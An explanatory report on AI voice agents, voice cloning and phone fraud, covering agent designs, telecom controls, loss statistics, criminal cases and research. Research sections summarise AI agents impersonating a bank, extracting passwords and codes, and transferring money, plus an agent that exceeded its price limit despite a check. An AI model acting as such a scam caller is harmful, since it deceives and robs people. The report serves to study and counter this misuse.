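# AI voice agents and phone fraud as an early test of misuse controls

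## How does an AI place a phone call, and who could stop it?

A voice agent is an AI system that can hold a phone conversation without a human operator. It listens, decides what to say and speaks in a synthetic, or computer-generated, voice. Many agents use a stock voice. Others use a voice clone, which software builds from a recording of a particular person to imitate them. Businesses use voice agents to take bookings and answer customers. Criminals use synthetic voices for impostor scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative, an official, a bank or a company. Political operatives have used cloned voices to mislead voters.

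Robocalls, an older technology, are calls that a machine places to many numbers, traditionally to play a recorded message. Some are lawful, and The Week's *What's being done to stop the robocall scourge* gives appointment reminders and political messages as examples. A sales robocall is illegal unless the recipient has agreed to it in writing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warns that its Do Not Call Registry does little against fraud, because only companies that obey the law consult the list.

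A recording cannot answer questions, so a robocall scam needed a person on the line as soon as the victim responded. A voice agent can cheaply take that person's place. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists a voice model that works over the phone at $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, excluding the cost of any additional AI model that does the reasoning.

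### Two designs for a voice agent

One common design chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. A separate component must detect when the other person has finished speaking. The alternative is a single model that takes in sound and puts out sound.

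*Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how OpenAI moved from a chain of separate programs to single voice models. The original ChatGPT Voice used a chain, and its replies were slow and stilted. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model but still waited for silence before it spoke, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a turn. GPT-Live, introduced in July 2026, listens while it speaks and passes harder work to a text model in the background. Early in 2026, *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) still described most practical systems as chains. By September, *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) described newer services as moving to single models, which avoid the delays between programs and keep information that a transcript loses.

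In ordinary conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 200 milliseconds. Chains rarely come near that, because each program has to wait for the one before it. A single model ought to be quicker, though in practice the difference can be small. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) compared two chained agents with GPT-Live at a freight company in Mexico. They played each agent the same recording of a trucker, in telephone-format audio, and compared 77 calls for each. The median wait for a real answer was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds with the chains and 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live, whose lead over the faster chain was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but that seems to leave out the time sound takes to travel through the network and OpenAI's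 service, which added about 1.4 seconds. The wait grew by about a second whenever an agent had to consult another program, for instance to check a price. The test didn't use an actual phone line, which would add to all of these figures.

Other builders report faster systems. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports a delay before the first sound of about 0.75 seconds for a chain and 0.70 seconds for a single model. The two designs are again similar in speed.

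They differ more in what somebody can monitor. A chain produces text at two points, before and after the language model. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends a chain for storing transcripts, running policy checks and generating speech only after an answer is approved. Nobody can inspect the stages inside a single model this way, but some monitoring is still possible. GPT-Live supplies transcripts alongside the sound, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's software checks input and output during the conversation and can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the conversation.

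A check that runs alongside speech can come too late. In the freight test, agents were supposed to clear each price with a separate program before saying it. GPT-Live began talking before the result came back in 65% of the replies that depended on such a check. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the 21,000 limit, after the program had rejected the amounts it tried. It also promised at least one unrecorded extra, such as priority on a later route, in 61 of 77 calls, compared with 16 and 20 for the chains. The gap is wide, but Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test these counts statistically.

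For fraud, who holds the transcript matters more. A company that hosts the agent can read the conversation as it happens, but if the operator runs the chain on private machines, nobody else can. As of March 2026, running an agent privately was much easier with a chain than with a single model. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a chain whose language model ran on the builders' own servers answered in 0.73 seconds at best, while the only single model they could host entirely themselves took about 146 seconds. On those figures, a scammer who wants no company listening in would choose the chain, the older of the two designs.

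### How software copies a voice

*Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, one of the leading voice companies, describes a clone as a representation of a voice, not a stored recording. The software picks up patterns such as timbre, rhythm, accent and pronunciation, and uses them to generate new speech, including sentences the person never said. ElevenLabs sells two versions. For an "instant" clone, the model refers to the sample each time it generates speech, without changing the model itself. For a "professional" clone, the company trains the model further on the person's recordings, which makes the voice more consistent across moods and styles. ElevenLabs' help pages set a minimum of 10 seconds of audio for an instant clone and recommend one to two minutes. A professional clone takes 30 minutes to three hours of audio and usually three to six hours of training.

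*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio, shorter than many voicemail greetings, and begins to speak in about a tenth of a second. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without going through its maker. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released another open-weight model, described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. A voice company can ask for proof of consent before it clones a voice, but software running on a private laptop has no such check.

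Voice conversion instead starts with a person speaking. The software separates what they say from how their voice sounds, swaps in the target's voice, and rebuilds the audio almost at once. The result keeps the speaker's rhythm and emotion. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reduced the total delay to 77 milliseconds, and *Zero-VC* (2026) ran comfortably faster than real time on a server CPU.

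Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expose Your Disguise* that voice conversion is the method suited to live fraud, because speech generated from text is too slow and too flat. Current speech models start quickly enough that the point about speed no longer holds. The paper's main finding is that converted speech keeps traces of the real speaker. Its system identified that speaker with up to 91% accuracy across seven conversion methods, and also worked on audio that had passed through real phone channels. An investigator would still need a recording of the suspect to compare, and the system would not help with speech generated from text, which carries no traces of the caller's voice.

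### Four uses that controls treat differently

These techniques combine into four kinds of call, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

| Use | Who talks | What a control can work with |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded message in a cloned voice | Nobody live; a recording plays | Many near-identical calls; long-standing rules on robocalls |
| Human caller with live voice conversion | A person, in someone else's voice | Traces of the caller's own voice; no agent platform and no script |
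| Agent with a generic voice | An AI system | A transcript, if a company hosts the agent; no clone, so no consent to check |
| Agent with a cloned voice | An AI system, in someone else's voice | The cloning step and the transcript, if companies host them |

Generic synthetic voices deserve more attention than they tend to get. Few people know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a scammer posing as the bank doesn't need to clone a voice. Cloning matters when the victim knows the voice being imitated, such as that of a grandchild, an employer or a politician.

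All four also have honest versions, which limits what a government can ban. The freight company built its agents to call truckers who had not agreed on a price by text. The restaurant-listing company Yelp uses GPT-Live to answer calls about reservations and food orders, and a healthcare firm uses it to help patients book appointments. People who are losing their speech to illness can keep speaking with a clone of their own voice. A ban on synthetic voices in phone calls would block all of these uses.

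### The path of one call

Suppose that a fraudster wants an agent to ring bank customers across the United States and pose as their bank.

The first company involved may be the one that supplies the AI's voice. It can see the customer's account, any sample recording and the lines the voice will speak, and it can refuse to clone a voice or close the account. ElevenLabs says it can trace any audio from its models to the user who generated it. But it lets outside services use its customers' voices through a software connection, so a voice company may see only one side of the conversation and not know who is being called.

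The agent platform, which runs the conversation, can see more than anyone else involved. It can read the operator's instructions and both sides of the call as text, and it can hang up mid-sentence. But an operator who downloads the models and runs the agent privately bypasses both the platform and the voice company.

The agent then needs a phone line. An internet calling service supplies one by converting between internet traffic and ordinary phone calls. OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP* tells developers to buy a number from a service such as Twilio to receive calls, and Agora's *Set up SIP trunk* shows how an agent can use the same kind of connection to call customers. The calling service can see who pays for an account, which numbers it dials, how many calls it makes and how long they last. It can limit the number of calls or cut off the account.

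The call then goes to the originating provider, the phone company that first puts it onto the public network. (The internet calling service may itself be that company.) This provider deals more directly with the caller than any other phone company on the path, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of phone networks, puts the heaviest duty on it. FCC rules already require it to take "affirmative, effective" measures to know its customers, but they don't list what it must ask them. In spring 2026 the FCC proposed such a list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the items as a verified name, physical address, government ID number and alternate phone number. The proposal also includes penalties for each call that breaks the rules.

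The originating provider also has to deal with caller ID, the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Our fraudster would like to display the bank's number, and showing a false number in this way is called spoofing. Phone companies cannot block every call whose displayed number differs from the line in use, because some of these calls are legal. A consumer guide on the website of the City of Upper Arlington, Ohio (2023), gives the example of a doctor who calls a patient from a personal mobile and displays the office number. Instead, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the provider digitally signs the caller ID information and adds a grade, called the attestation. An A means that the provider knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can confirm neither. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes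 the signed package as containing the signing company's name, the calling number and the grade. The provider does not check the voice or the words for this grade, so a call made with a perfectly cloned voice from a properly rented number can earn an A.

Intermediate providers may then carry the call across the country. If it comes from a phone company abroad, the first US company to receive it is the gateway provider. These firms do not know the caller, but they can see which company sent them the call, how it was signed and how much traffic that company sends. FCC rules require them to take reasonable steps against companies that send them illegal calls in bulk. A fraudster overseas can avoid the gateway provider by renting service from a US provider over the internet.

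The terminating provider, the victim's phone company, checks the signature and decides whether to connect the call, label it "potential scam" or block it. It relies largely on call patterns and complaints. This works for mass recorded calls, but a single call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice doesn't create a pattern to detect.

Phone companies can also trace a suspect call afterwards by following it from company to company until they find its source. This process, called a traceback, works only if each company answers the request.

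An app or a label from the phone company may warn the person receiving the call, but that person is the first to hear the voice without knowing it may be synthetic. The standard advice on an FCC tip card is to hang up and call back on a number from a bill, an account statement or an official website. This advice is sound however good the voice clone is, because spoofing changes the caller ID on an incoming call but doesn't redirect calls made to the bank's real number.

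The bank is the last party that could stop the fraud. It normally has no access to the conversation, but it can see the amount of the payment, the receiving account and whether either is unusual for this customer. It can delay the transfer, ask questions or refuse. The fraud is hard to catch at this stage because the request comes from the real customer, who has logged in properly and believes the story.

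A call between two accounts on a messaging app does not go through the phone companies. The FCC defines voice service as one that connects to the public phone network and uses ordinary phone numbers, which appears to leave such calls outside its signing and blocking rules. These calls have no attestation, gateway or traceback. The app's owner can see the accounts and suspend them, but it cannot listen to calls on an encrypted service. If the victim then pays by bank transfer, the bank can intervene just as it could after an ordinary phone call.

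## How much phone fraud uses synthetic voices?

Nobody has a reliable count. US agencies publish how much money people report losing to fraud and how the scammer first reached them, and the FBI's figures for 2025 were its first to label complaints that mention AI. These totals don't measure how often the voice on the line was synthetic, but they give a rough idea of how large phone fraud is and how small a part of it victims connect with AI.

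### What people report losing

The FTC received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, nearly a third of all its fraud reports. Reported losses were $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Scammers posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion of this, with the largest losses going to those posing as banks. Scammers posing as government agencies took about $920 million. Some of the costliest scams start with a fake security alert and persuade people to move their money to "protect" it, so a victim can lose everything in the account.

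Many impostor scams involve no voice. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025, and the FTC (2026) attributed part of the rise to messages about unpaid road tolls.

People lost $1.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began with a phone call, compared with $2.1 billion for social media, $639 million for text messages and $569 million for email, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026), which draws on FTC data. Among reports in which people lost money and named a contact method, 11% involved phone calls, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). People aged 80 and over lost more to scams that began with a call than to those that began any other way.

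The $1.1 billion combines losses to human callers, recordings and voice agents. It also leaves out losses from scams in which the call came later, because the FTC sorts reports by how the scammer first made contact. If a scammer emails first and then phones, the FTC counts the loss under email.

Most fraud victims never report it. The FTC cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts reported losses to all fraud at over $12 billion in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. The FTC estimated that the full cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. The 2025 total is also incomplete because the FTC took no reports during that year's government shutdown.

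Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, told Congress in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, each largely on its own.

### Complaints that mention AI

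The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of these complaints "AI Related", with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of the complaints and 4.3% of the losses. The FBI did not record AI in earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend.

The label applies to any complaint that mentions AI, whether or not the criminals used it. It would include someone who lost money to a bogus fund that promised AI-driven trading, and the FTC has sued several companies over false claims about what their AI products could earn. It would miss a woman who wired money to a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice if she never suspected a clone, because her complaint wouldn't mention AI.

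The table shows the FBI's figures for losses from investment fraud and the six other types of crime in which a caller might most plausibly pose as someone else. In "business email compromise", a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to make a company send a payment. Despite the name, some of these frauds include phone calls.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to that crime |
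|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes criminals using AI in these scams to generate thousands of different conversations with prospective victims and to fake celebrity endorsements in video and audio, but little of this activity takes place over the phone.

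Only one figure in the FBI report comes close to isolating cloned voices. Victims lost over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related total, to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. The FBI lists these scams among its examples of voice cloning. It also mentions cloned voices in business email compromise, but its $30 million figure for that category also covers AI-written emails.

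Every row except investment adds up to $89 million, about a tenth of the AI-related losses. This total is only a rough guide to losses from synthetic-voice calls. It includes scams conducted entirely in writing, but the true figure could still be higher because the total excludes any investment scam that used a call. The FBI's breakdown by crime also leaves out about 8,900 AI-related complaints, with some $95 million in losses.

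The FBI draws a stronger conclusion than its data support. It reports that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion, far more than the $632 million in complaints that mention AI, and takes the gap as proof that many victims do not realize how far AI is involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

The $893 million figure is widely cited, often alongside voice cloning. AARP, the US organization for older people, described it as losses to AI-related scams and gave cloned voices in family-distress calls as its first example, ahead of deepfakes in investment schemes. In the FBI's data, investment losses are over a hundred times larger than losses from family-distress calls. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) states the investment share but opens with a call in a grandchild's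 voice.

In *The Scam Economy* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the "true" cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. It based this estimate on a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, which found that about 14% of financial fraud victims report to law enforcement. One divided by 0.14 is about 7.1, so the group multiplied the $893 million figure by 7.1.

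Adjusting for unreported losses is reasonable in principle. But the 14% is a share of victims, not dollars, so the calculation works only if victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. If people are more likely to report large losses than small ones, $6.3 billion is too high. The multiplier is also based on financial fraud in general, from years before cheap voice cloning, and nobody knows whether victims of AI scams report at the same rate.

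The estimate also depends heavily on which survey supplies the reporting rate. At the 4.8% rate that the FTC cites, the same $893 million would become $18.6 billion. The Consumer Federation acknowledges that some studies find rates of 4% to 5% and calls its own multiplier conservative. With either rate, the estimate is still based on complaints that mention AI, whether or not the crimes used it.

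The Consumer Federation also made an error in its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). After giving an overall total of $148.2 billion, it wrote that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", although the total already includes that sum. The $6.3 billion is nearly useless as a measure of synthetic voices. Applying the same multiplier to distress calls gives about $36 million.

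### What victims can know

Surveys can count unreported crime because they ask people directly. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. They also estimated that 12% of the scams in their survey involved AI or a deepfake (a fake video, image or recording of a real person). Arshad (2026), who reports these figures in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, notes that the 12% may be too low because victims don't always realize that AI was involved.

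The figure may also be too high, because someone who has heard about voice cloning may later decide that a stranger sobbing down a bad line must have been a clone. A poll about "deepfake calls" measures how many people believe they have had one. This is useful for studying how much people still trust the phone, but it does not measure crime.

The 12% is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, but the two figures need not conflict. The FBI counts only people who file a complaint and mention AI in it, whereas Gallup drew on people who may never have complained to anyone. Both figures rely on what victims noticed or assumed. To establish that a voice was synthetic, an investigator would usually need the software and files that the criminals used, or a recording of the call, which few people make when they believe they are talking to a relative.

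### Three cases and the evidence in each

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When she reached the grocery store where he had promised to release her daughter, her daughter wasn't there. Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

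The evidence for AI here is the mother's certainty that she heard her daughter's voice. Arshad mentions no recording or technical test, and the police were still investigating. A clone is quite possible, because the software needs so little audio. But the caller quickly cut off the clip, which was full of sobbing, and a terrified parent might have mistaken another person's crying for her child's. The rest of the call needed no AI, since it consisted of a man giving the mother orders, forbidding her to speak and keeping her moving.

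A much larger case reached the public on November 5, 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over the alleged theft of about $129 million from companies in several countries. The charges are allegations, and no court has tried them. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the method as prosecutors describe it:

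1. Someone in a company's accounting department received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction.
2. A phone or video call followed, in which the group used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
3. The "chief executive" sent the employee to a lawyer at a major law firm, whom the group also impersonated.
4. The "lawyer" told the employee where to wire the money.

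The group allegedly tried this on thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. According to prosecutors, one of the men mostly played the British lawyers himself, working from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds that the script included lines discouraging employees from talking to their colleagues.

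This is better evidence than a victim's impression because investigators have had access to at least some material from the suspects' side. But the prosecutors' announcement does not name the software or explain how the imitation worked, so the public cannot yet tell whether the chief executive's voice was produced by live voice conversion or generated from text.

The case also suggests that the FBI's count misses a good deal. Prosecutors itemized losses for six victims, among them two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. Bot Mutiny added these up to about $31.9 million, of which the five American victims account for $20.4 million. In all of 2025, the FBI recorded $30.3 million in losses from business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI. The alleged thefts ran from 2024 to 2026, so the periods do not match, but the American losses attributed to this one group still equal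 two-thirds of a year's national figure. Some companies may not file a complaint, and others may file one without mentioning AI.

The best-known corporate case dates from 2024, when a finance worker in Hong Kong at Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said all of them were AI-generated fakes. The worker had at first suspected phishing, but dropped the suspicion because the others on the call looked and sounded like people he knew, so the imitation clearly mattered to the outcome. But he saw familiar faces as well as hearing familiar voices, so the case doesn't show what a synthetic voice can do alone on the phone.

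### Evidence of criminals using voice agents

None of these cases is a documented use of a voice agent. In the California case, a man did the talking. In the New York case, a man allegedly played the lawyer, the role the group used to give payment instructions. It is unclear from Arshad's account of the Arup fraud whether people were speaking behind the fake faces.

Official statistics don't show how much phone fraud uses synthetic voices. The FTC's contact-method figures count calls from people and machines together, and the FBI uses a single AI label for voice clones, chatbots, fake videos and agents. The nearest thing to an automated agent in the FBI's report is the use of AI to produce thousands of conversations in investment scams. Those scams usually move to messaging apps soon after they begin, so most of the automated conversations are presumably written. A group that already automates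 its messages would need little extra work to automate its calls.

That is thin evidence of use, but it is also weak evidence of absence. Victims have little reason to mention AI when an agent posing as a bank uses a stock voice, and people who hang up on it rarely complain at all. Court cases also take years to appear. The men charged in November 2026 had allegedly started in 2024, and with a similar delay, a group that began using voice agents this year would not reach court until about 2028. There is therefore some documentary evidence that criminals use cloned voices, but their use of voice agents is still mostly inferred from what the technology can do and what it costs.

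### A small addition or a change of scale?

There is a good case that AI has so far added little to phone fraud. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026) reports that when FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson testified to a Senate committee in April 2026, he emphasized foreign call centers in places where the agency's lawsuits deter no one. The FTC's summaries of five cases it brought in 2025 under its rule against impersonating businesses and government also mention no synthetic voices. Those cases involved, among other things, tax relief, health insurance and debts that did not exist.

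The growth in reported losses has other apparent causes too. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses reported to the FTC in 2025, and the agency attributes the rise since 2020 largely to more people losing $100,000 or more. Phone calls may even be becoming a less common way to reach victims. The National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) reports that complaints to the advocacy group about scams that began by phone fell 42% in 2025, though this is weak evidence because it comes from 1,376 people who chose to write in.

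In the National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams Report*, John Breyault, who leads the League's work on fraud, argues that AI lets criminals reach more targets by quickly writing realistic messages and cloning voices. The economics of phone calls lend this view some support. Dialing has been cheap for years, and Americans received more than 50 billion robocalls in 2025, according to a count by the call-blocking company YouMail that PBS reported. But scammers had to pay people to do the talking, and a voice agent can replace those people.

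How much a criminal would save is less clear. The FBI says cryptocurrency investment scams are largely run by organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor. Wages are hardly the main expense for such a group, but voice agents would let it call in more languages and for longer hours, without workers to guard. The bigger change might come from newcomers, since a person with a laptop could run a calling operation without recruiting anyone.

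Voice cloning makes a single call more convincing, which matters most where one employee can send millions of dollars. AI already seems to be a serious addition to that kind of fraud, based on the New York and Hong Kong cases and the gap they expose in the FBI's count. The documented sums are far smaller for fraud against families, and the evidence is often a frightened person's account of what they heard. Automation would increase the number of conversations, but no published figure measures that yet.

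The FBI's figures for 2026 will allow the first year-on-year comparison, but mentions of AI could rise simply because more people have heard of voice cloning. Phone records would be better evidence. Recorded robocalls tend to be short, and a call center needs one worker for each conversation, so an account with hundreds of long conversations at once is probably running AI agents. But many legitimate businesses now use agents this way too, so a phone company would still have to find out what the agents were saying to identify fraud.

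## Can an AI agent run a scam call by itself, and do people believe it?

By late 2024, researchers had built voice agents that could carry out a phone scam from the greeting to the theft without human help. Testing whether people believe such a caller is harder, because researchers cannot steal from real victims. They have instead used pretend victims, invented secrets and recordings, each of which leaves out something that matters in a real call.

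### An agent that moves the money

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an agent could complete the practical steps of a scam. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could listen and speak, short instructions for each scam and five basic tools for using a web browser. The whole program was about 1,000 lines of code.

In the bank scam, the agent introduced itself as "John from Bank of America" and mentioned unusual activity on the account. It then worked through four steps:

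1. It asked for the victim's username and password.
2. It logged in to the bank's real website while the victim stayed on the line.
3. It asked for the security code that the bank had just sent.
4. It entered the code, found a recipient and sent a transfer.

This took 26 browser actions and about three minutes. Several actions failed, including two attempts to fill in the amount, and the agent retried them until they worked. The researchers confirmed that the money had moved.

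Fang and colleagues ran each of five scams five times, and the agent succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts, or 36%. The success rate ranged from 60% for stealing a Gmail login to 20% for a bank transfer and for posing as a tax official to collect a gift card. In many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing, such as writing down the wrong password. Bank of America's complicated website caused others. The researchers expected later models to do better, so 36% is more useful as a minimum than as an estimate for today's agents.

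None of this tested persuasion. The researchers played a trusting victim who handed over whatever the agent asked for.

### Getting secrets out of volunteers

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an automated caller phone people who could refuse its requests. Vishing, short for voice phishing, means tricking people by phone into giving up information. The caller, ViKing, linked Google's speech recognition, an OpenAI language model and a stock voice from ElevenLabs, and ran over an ordinary phone line.

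The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each had a page of company information and took three calls from ViKing, two of them harmless. In the other, ViKing tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or Social Security number, all of which were made up. The participants had signed up for studies that might deceive them, but they learned only afterwards that the callers were AI.

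In all, 124 of the 240 volunteers (52%) gave up the secret. The researchers had split them into four groups of 60, each with a stronger warning than the last. In the group with no warning, 77% disclosed the secret. In the last group, whose instructions mentioned earlier phone attacks on the company, 33% did.

ViKing improvised well, inventing job titles and email addresses when volunteers asked who was calling. But it introduced itself to one volunteer using the volunteer's own name, and it sometimes read out the words "insert CEO's name here".

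Of the 116 volunteers who did not give up the secret, 48 put ViKing off, for example by suggesting that it email the company's general address, and ViKing then hung up. Putting the caller off resembles the usual advice to hang up and call back on a known number, and it works without the person having to judge the voice.

The percentages don't carry over to real fraud. A volunteer loses nothing by reading out an invented password, and someone paid to play a secretary may feel that answering questions is the job. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether a person with the same script would have done better.

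Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* found that chatbots had weak defenses against requests to help write scams. Digital Watch's *Generative AI enables rapid phishing attacks on older users* notes, however, that some declined at first.

### Newer voices and 4,100 listeners

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI voice systems with human voices. Each of the 4,100 US adults in the study received a recording or transcript of one call. The scam scripts included fake Mastercard or Gmail account support, a donation request, and a sister in distress whose voice was cloned with ElevenLabs.

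Across all the AI scam calls, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The call in a sister's cloned voice had the highest rate, at 36.1%. The rate for a human voice asking for a donation was 32.6%, according to a summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. The odds that a listener would comply were about three times as high for a donation request as for the Mastercard call, and more than five times as high for the sister call as for the Mastercard call.

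The cloned voice may not explain the sister call's success, because that call also used a different story from the others. Almost everyone who heard the voice was presumably hearing a stranger, so the experiment can't show how much the voice of the listener's own sister would add.

The 16.5% figure probably overstates how many people would do what the caller asked, because it counts everyone who answered "unsure". It also comes from people's answers about a recording, which can't respond to doubts or keep up the pressure, and a listener can say yes in a survey without having to find a bank card. A live agent might persuade more people or fewer, and research on newer voices so far gives little guidance on which.

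### The cost of a success

ViKing's scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average and cost $0.385, nearly three-quarters of which was for the synthetic voice. Dividing the cost of a call by the share of calls that succeeded gives a cost per success of $0.50 with volunteers who had no warning and $1.16 with those who had the strongest warning.

Fang and colleagues reported costs only for attempts that worked, such as $2.51 for the bank transfer. A scammer also has to pay for the failures. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each successful bank transfer would cost $12.55 at a success rate of 20%.

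The table below compares ViKing with a newer agent and two human callers. Every row assumes a 109-second call, ViKing's phone charge of about three cents and ViKing's success rates. The newer agent's row uses OpenAI's 2026 price of $0.05 a minute for the voice model alone. The two human callers' wages are illustrative.

| Caller | Cost per call | Cost per success, no warning | Cost per success, strongest warning |
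|---|---|---|---|
| ViKing, 2024 | $0.39 | $0.50 | $1.16 |
| Agent at OpenAI's 2026 price | $0.12 | $0.16 | $0.37 |
| Person paid $2 an hour | $0.09 | $0.12 | $0.28 |
| Person paid $20 an hour | $0.64 | $0.83 | $1.92 |

A "success" here means getting someone to reveal an invented secret, so the table compares the cost of callers, not the cost of a real fraud. It also understates the cost of human callers because it treats every minute of a shift as talking time, while OpenAI charges by the minute of conversation. A worker paid $2 an hour costs more than the 2026 agent once dialing, waiting and breaks take up more than a third of the shift.

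Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. A human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems would also lose money, while those from Google, ElevenLabs and the voice company Sesame would earn $1 to $3 an hour. The team estimated that building an AI caller would cost $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. A caller with an ElevenLabs voice would need 226 days of nonstop calling to earn that back, and one with a Sesame voice would need 655 days.

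Those periods are for one conversation at a time. An operator running 100 at once would recover the money in two to seven days if the hourly profit stayed the same, but a modest fall in the share of people who comply could eliminate the $1 to $3 margin.

US wages are also the wrong comparison for much of this crime. Fred Heiding, who led the study, wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects that to change in the coming years. He says AI is already more cost-efficient than workers in poorer countries for scam emails.

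### Can listeners hear the difference?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports two tests that used ElevenLabs clones of 220 people's voices. In the first, the researchers played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

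In the second test, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That should expose a recording, but they did not test this on a voice agent, which can answer such questions.

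It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse on a real call. These listeners had never heard the speakers before, whereas a mother knows her daughter's voice well. But the listeners were also concentrating on clear audio, and nobody was telling them that a relative was in danger.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), two American men and two stock AI voices read the first 10 to 15 seconds of actual bank, tax, lottery and prize scam scripts, in calm and urgent versions. The 22 participants labeled 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, which the researchers describe as below chance.

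The result is less bad than that description suggests, because participants could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone picking at random from the three options would score 33%. The researchers also calculated sensitivity, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favoring one answer. It was about zero, so participants couldn't tell the voices apart, but they weren't reliably choosing the wrong answer either. The researchers used only four voices, so the result may also partly reflect which ones they chose.

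The reasons people gave help explain the confusion. They treated pauses, breathing and "ums" as signs of a human, but the researchers had scripted pauses and "ums" for both kinds of voice. They treated flat or very clean speech as a sign of a machine, which led them to mislabel real people. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones.

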